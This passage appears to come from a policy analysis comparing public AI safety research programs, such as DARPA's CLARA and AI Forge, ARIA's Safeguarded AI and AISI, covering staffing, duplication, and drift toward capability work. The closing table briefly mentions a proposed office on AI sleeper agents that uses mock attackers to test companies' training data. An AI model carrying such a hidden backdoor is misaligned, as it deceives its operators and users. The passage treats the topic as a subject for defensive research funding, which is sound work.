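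The two research campaigns in the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill are a much cheaper option, because IARPA already has the staff and legal powers to run them.

### Managers, duplication and drift

A new agency would need program managers who understand AI safety, can run a large project and are willing to leave a well-paid job for a few years. Such people are scarce, but an agency would not need many. With four-year terms, an agency running ten programs has to hire two or three managers a year, and an agency running four has to hire one. A single program inside DARPA or ARIA needs only one manager to begin with, which is a strong argument for starting there.

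The shortage also gives a few people a lot of influence. Grosof's program favours methods of reasoning that he helped develop, and his briefing cites his own papers and software in support. That may simply mean he knows the field well, but an outside reviewer should check that CLARA doesn't mark down teams that use a different approach. Dalrymple, the founding director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI, was once among the strongest advocates of formal verification. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5 percent and now pursues a different approach to alignment. Safeguarded AI could continue because Ammann already knew the work, and every safety program should have a deputy who could take over.

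Duplication is a more serious problem than it was in 2024. Dalrymple described a clear division of labour, in which AISI would do technical work that directly informed policy and ARIA would fund fundamental research that might produce results in three to ten years. Since then, AISI has started funding alignment research at universities, and ARIA has moved to cybersecurity projects lasting 15 months at most. In the United States, CLARA and AI Forge are both within DARPA and both work on assurance.

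Some duplication is useful if the teams take independent approaches to the problem. Agencies should avoid duplicating each other's approaches and, even more, the expensive equipment for testing them. For example, ARIA's red team could use AISI's simulated networks and attacking agents, and AISI would learn whether verified software stops the models it tests. AI Forge is better placed for this kind of sharing because CAISI is a partner.

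The hardest objection to answer is that safety funding may make AI more capable. ARIA avoided this when it dropped its £18 million machine-learning competition, leaving companies to develop what they were going to develop anyway. But in the same announcement, Dalrymple said that AI companies could use ARIA's free tools to train models in formal reasoning. Models that are better at proving software secure are probably also better at attacking it, because a failed proof can point to the input that breaks a program. ARIA is betting that defenders will benefit more. That is plausible for new software, but hospitals and power companies often take years to replace old systems, which attackers can exploit in the meantime.

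AI Forge has a similar problem. One of its interpretability challenges is meant to advance AI systems that carry out scientific research, as well as ways to check their results. Another challenge is about protecting systems that keep learning while in use, and DARPA holds that their military benefits outweigh the risks. Research on making these systems secure is worth funding, but a safety program should be free to conclude that some uses are too dangerous.

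Before approving a project, a funder can limit the drift by asking whether companies would do the work without public money and how much the work would improve a model's general abilities. Evaluators can measure that improvement by running ordinary capability tests before and after, as Ren and colleagues' findings suggest they should. Asking these questions would not have stopped Safeguarded AI from moving towards security software, which is useful and easier to verify than an AI system. To prevent that kind of drift, a funder has to reserve money for the original problem.

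| Design | What it takes from the ARPA model | What it changes | Money and stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARA | One manager, fixed phases, numerical targets | Requires proofs as well as scores; validators plan tests with the performers | Two years, with a planned start in June 2026 |
| AI Forge | Short projects on hard problems | Companies and agencies help choose the problems; no common test | No budget in DARPA's report; universities consulted in June 2026 |
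| Safeguarded AI | A director who can redirect or stop work | Proofs, open specifications and repeated attacks by a red team | £59 million, ending in late 2027 |
| IFP's office for AI sleeper agents | Concentration on one technical problem | Mock attackers test companies' data and training | $250 million pilot, proposed |
| National center for AI reliability and security | Little beyond its technical mission | Permanent staff and testing | Proposed |
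| Independent research organisations | Freedom from ordinary grant rules | Funds an organisation rather than a project | Proposed by IFP; NSF has started X-Labs |
| Senate bill's research campaigns | Uses IARPA itself | Congress chooses the problems and sets very short deadlines | No separate money; not yet law when the committee approved it in May 2026 |
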